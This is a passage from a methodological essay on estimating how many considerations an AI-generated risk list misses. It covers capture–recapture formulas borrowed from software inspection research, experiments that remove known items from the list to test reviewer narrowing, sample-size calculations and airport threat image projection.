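| Alone, with misses unrelated to the model's | 20 | 14 | 34 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| After reading the AI list | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Alone, but finding the same easy points as the model | 20 | 17 | 31 | 33 | 2 | 9 |
| Alone, concentrating on what the model rarely covers | 20 | 10 | 38 | 56 | 18 | 2 |

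The last row shows an error in the other direction. An expert who knows the site and looks mainly for local problems will share few points with the model, and because the overlap is small, the formula gives a high estimate of what is missing.

Having some points that are harder than others for the model alone doesn't bias the estimate. In the first row, the model may have omitted an entire subject, but the estimate is right because the expert found half of the listed points and half of the omitted ones. The estimate is wrong when the same points are hard for both the model and the expert.

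El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this for pairs of software inspectors looking for the same 30 defects. In one case, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of ten easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Together, the two inspectors found about 12 defects on average. Chapman's formula typically estimated a total of 14, which implied that they had missed about two defects when they had actually missed about 18.

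### How the estimates did in software inspection

Software engineers have tried capture–recapture on real documents that several inspectors separately checked for defects before anyone wrote the program. In an early application, Stephen Eick and colleagues had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak support because people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out, so an estimate that is too low would also seem plausible to them.

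Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, had a better check because they knew of defects that inspectors could miss. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had reviewed requirements documents. Two of the documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, contained 29 and 27 defects that their writers had made by accident. The known defects in the satellite software documents had been found during later development. For every possible combination of two or more inspectors, the researchers compared the estimated number of defects with the known number.

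The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use, and even the best method for three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the typical error of the better methods fell to between 5% and 16%, though individual estimates could be much further off.

Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it uses the points that only one person found:

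N ≈ D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k,

where k is the number of experts, D is the number of distinct considerations they found together, and f₁ is the number that only one of them found. Suppose four experts who all searched first found 32 considerations, 12 of which only one expert named. The estimate is 32 + 12 × 3/4 = 41. If adding the AI list brings the finished review to 37, about four seem to be missing.

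A split panel produces only two independent lists, which are too few for a dependable estimate. This is another reason to have all four experts search before reading the list when an omission could be serious.

The estimates are usually too low, but there are limits to how well organisers can correct them by adding a fixed percentage. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports an attempt to do this using the errors from earlier inspections, and the data confirmed the approach's theoretical limits. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success by separating the faults that many inspectors found from those that few found. But their inspectors were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, which have little in common with a project's risks.

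Researchers have tested capture-recapture more than they have applied it. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations favoured the jackknife but that the field still needed experience from applying the technique. A later paper, *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), extends it to crowds of testers, using the overlap between batches of their reports to predict how many bugs a program contains.

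A low estimate of the total number of defects can still lead to the right decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and their organisation requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low and makes the inspection look 83% complete instead of 67%, but the document passes either way. In their simulations, deciding with Chapman's formula was better than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice.

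Reviews with a higher standard leave less room for error. In the third row of the table, the merged list seems to contain 94% of the considerations (31 of 33) but actually contains 78%. An organiser who wanted at least 85% would approve the list when they should have asked for another search. The estimate is therefore safer as a reason to keep searching than as a reason to stop. A high estimate of missing considerations may be a false alarm if the expert and the model cover different subjects, but a second search will usually show this within a few hours.

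### Which assumptions an AI list breaks

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that counted patients by comparing two incomplete databases, gives six conditions for the method. Every case must be real, all cases must be equally easy to capture, the population must stay the same, the sources must cover the same time and place, every match must be correct, and the sources must be independent. AI lists can violate most of these conditions, even if the expert never sees the lists.

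AI lists contain false items, which the organiser has to remove before using the formula. If the example's AI list has six false items as well as its 28 valid ones, and nobody removes them, the estimate rises from 40 to about 49 (34 × 20 / 14). False items in an expert's list cause the same error.

Matching items is harder than matching patients. Suppose the person merging the lists overlooks two of the 14 matches, perhaps because the expert wrote "former staff can still log in" and the model wrote "access rights outlast employment". The overlap falls to 12, the estimate rises to 47, and 11 considerations seem to be missing instead of six. If the person instead wrongly matches two pairs of different items, the overlap rises to 16, the estimate falls to 35, and only three seem to be missing. To see how much the estimate depends on the matching, the organiser can have two people match the lists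 separately and calculate the estimate from each result.

The expert and the model also need to work from the same material. If the expert read a newer version of the project plan, some of the risks the expert found didn't exist when the model wrote its list. The estimate also covers only risks that at least one of them could have found, so if neither had the maintenance records, it leaves out any risk that depends on them.

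Comparing two AI lists is particularly misleading, because models tend to leave out the same things. Suppose there are 40 valid considerations, and two models each list 28 of them and share 25. The formula gives a total of about 31, which is also the number on their merged list, so the pair would seem to have found everything when they had missed nine.

### Removing known items from the list

Capture–recapture can't show whether a list narrowed the search, because the method needs reviewers who haven't seen the list. A more direct test is to leave some items that the organiser knows are valid off the list, much as researchers planted issues in the code-review experiment.

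The organiser takes an AI list whose items other experts have already judged and removes six valid items at random. A random half of the reviewers read the shortened list and then search for considerations it lacks. The other half search before seeing any list. The organiser then compares how many of the removed items each group found. In the running example, the shortened list has 22 valid items and lacks 18 considerations, of which the organiser knows only the six that were removed.

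It is better to remove a different six items for each reviewer. If everyone has the same six removed and one of them is very obvious, that item could have a large effect on the result. For a reviewer who searches first, the organiser draws six items in the same way and counts how many the reviewer found, although the draw doesn't change what the reviewer sees.

Removing an item from the list must leave no trace, because a gap in the numbering, an empty heading or a phrase such as "like the power failure above" would show reviewers what was removed. If the list mentions the same risk twice in different words, both mentions have to be removed.

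Both groups should have the same amount of time to search, not counting the time spent judging the list. Reviewers who read the list first can then spend all of that time on new points, while the others spend some of it finding and writing down points that are on the list. If the first group still finds fewer of the removed items, the list has probably narrowed the search. An organiser who wants to know which order makes better use of reviewers' time would instead give both groups the same total time.

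### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers who search first find half the removed items (p₁ = 50%) and those who read the list first find a quarter (p₂ = 25%). The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. With p̄ as the average of the two shares, 37.5%, the number of observations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

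= (1.342 + 0.556)² / 0.0625 ≈ 58.

An observation here is one removed item that one reviewer either finds or misses. Six items per reviewer would seem to call for ten reviewers in each group, but results from the same person aren't independent. Someone who finds one removed item is probably a thorough searcher and more likely to find the next. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is zero if finding one item says nothing about the others, and one if every reviewer finds either all of them or none. With k items per reviewer, the number of observations has to grow by a factor of

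1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

If ρ is 0.1, the factor for six items is 1.5. The test then needs 87 observations, or about 15 reviewers per group. The value of 0.1 is a guess, and the table also gives the numbers for a correlation of 0.3. In every row, reviewers who search first find half the removed items.

| Found by reviewers who read the list first | Independent observations per group | Reviewers per group if ρ = 0.1 | Reviewers per group if ρ = 0.3 |
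|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 26 | 7 | 11 |
| 25% | 58 | 15 | 25 |
| 40% | 388 | 97 | 162 |

Few organisations could recruit enough experts to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of the model's omissions that reviewers find. They may not need to, since that fall lowers coverage by only three points when the model lists 70% of the valid considerations. But a test with 15 reviewers per group that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the list has no effect.

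Removing more items reduces the number of reviewers needed, but not by much. With 12 items each and ρ at 0.1, the test needs 11 reviewers per group instead of 15. The list would then contain only 16 of the 40 considerations, so the result would apply to a much weaker list than the one the organiser plans to use.

The thirty experts can be spread across several projects. An organisation that runs five reviews a year with six experts each could randomly assign three experts to each order in every review and combine the results at the end of the year. It should compare the two orders within each project, because the removed items may be easier to find in some projects than others.

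The simplest analysis is to calculate the share of removed items that each reviewer found and compare the two groups' averages. This treats each reviewer as one result, so it doesn't wrongly count one reviewer's six related answers as six independent ones.

### Scoring the answers and briefing the reviewers

Judges have to decide whether "the generator might not start" counts as finding the removed item "backup power fails during an outage". A judge who expects the AI list to do harm may be stricter with reviewers who read it first, so the judges shouldn't know which group a reviewer was in, and the rule for a match should be written down before they start. The rule for merging lists works here too. A reviewer has found the removed item if dealing with their point would also deal with that item.

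A submission can reveal which group the reviewer was in. Reviewers who read the list first submit a short set of additions, perhaps with remarks such as "not covered above", while the others submit a full list. An assistant should therefore delete such remarks and hide where each point came from, as when experts judge the items in an ordinary review. Two judges should separately score each point, and a third should settle disagreements.

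Judges should also count valid points that were neither on the AI list nor among the removed items, since these are the AI's real omissions. There may be too few of them for a firm comparison, but if reading the list leads reviewers to find fewer removed items and just as many real omissions, the test may be measuring something that matters little in practice.

The organiser has to tell the reviewers something about the removal. If they think the shortened list is the model's best work and later learn otherwise, they may stop trusting the lists or the organiser. But if they know that exactly six items are gone, they may stop searching once they have found six. A reasonable compromise is to tell both groups, in the same words, that some reviews include a quality check in which the organiser has changed the AI list, and that a full explanation will follow.

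Even this general notice may make reviewers search harder than usual, in which case the test would underestimate the harm in ordinary work. The organiser can reduce this effect by giving the notice months ahead and running the check only occasionally. If the review is for a real decision, the organiser must restore the removed items to the list before anyone signs off.

### Removed items can be easier than real omissions

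People often think of the same points that the model produced, so reviewers may find a much larger share of the removed items than of the real omissions. In the example where the expert and the model found the same easy points, the expert found 17 of the 28 valid items on the AI list (61%) but three of the 12 omissions (25%). If six of the 28 were removed at random, that expert would find three or four of them on average and seem much better at finding omissions than they are.

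Software testers had this problem with error seeding, which Harlan Mills proposed in 1972. He planted artificial bugs in a program before testing and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs were left. If testers find eight of ten planted bugs and 20 real ones, they have apparently found 80% of the real bugs, so the program had 25 and five remain. But according to Briand and colleagues, John Musa and colleagues argued that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers had found only half of the real bugs, 20 would remain instead of five.

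In 1973, S. L. Basin proposed a method that didn't require planted bugs. Two testers searched separately, and he treated the first tester's finds as the marked bugs. The same calculation can be used to compare an expert's list with a model's. The estimate is inaccurate when both testers find the same easy bugs.

Easy targets are less of a problem in the removed-item test than in error seeding, because the test compares two groups looking for the same kind of item. A result such as "50% against 25%" is evidence of narrowing even if neither figure is a good estimate of recall on omissions. However, the difference may not be the same size for rare items. The memory experiments suggest that seeing part of a list interferes most with the recall of common items, so the drop in recall could be smaller for rare ones. It could also be larger, if people need a long uninterrupted search to find them.

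To get harder targets, the organiser can run the model ten times and remove valid items that appeared in only one or two of the lists. If the organisation has the records, a better method is to reuse an old project in which a large panel searched independently. The points that the panel found and the model missed are real omissions. The organiser can give new reviewers the original AI list, unaltered, and count how many of those points they find. The reviewers must not know the project. Points that the panel also missed still go uncounted, but this method comes closest to the reviewers' real task.

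### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used hidden targets during routine screening for many years. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. Officers almost never see a real bomb, so the planted images give them something to find and regular feedback on their performance. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if they miss too many of these images.

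Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers detected 88% of the planted threats. The researchers had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the extra misses they had deliberately included, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

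The 88% probably overstates how often officers would notice a real weapon, since an unrealistic image is usually easier to spot. Officers could also learn to look for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, partly because those who detect more planted threats also do better on a certification test.

When the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when it put the weapon in a bag. The researchers discuss one solution, preparing complete images in advance so that someone can check them. An organiser can do the same with a shortened AI list by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original where something seems to have been cut.

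Routinely removing one or two valid items from some of the lists might also help reviewers who mostly get excellent AI lists and could stop searching because they so rarely find an omission. Reviewers who search will then sometimes find a missing item, and the organiser can show them afterwards what they overlooked. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this with AI lists. An organiser who tries it should use the results to compare orders of work or to help reviewers improve, and shouldn't report "our experts find 88% of what the model misses", because the model's real omissions are likely to be harder to find.
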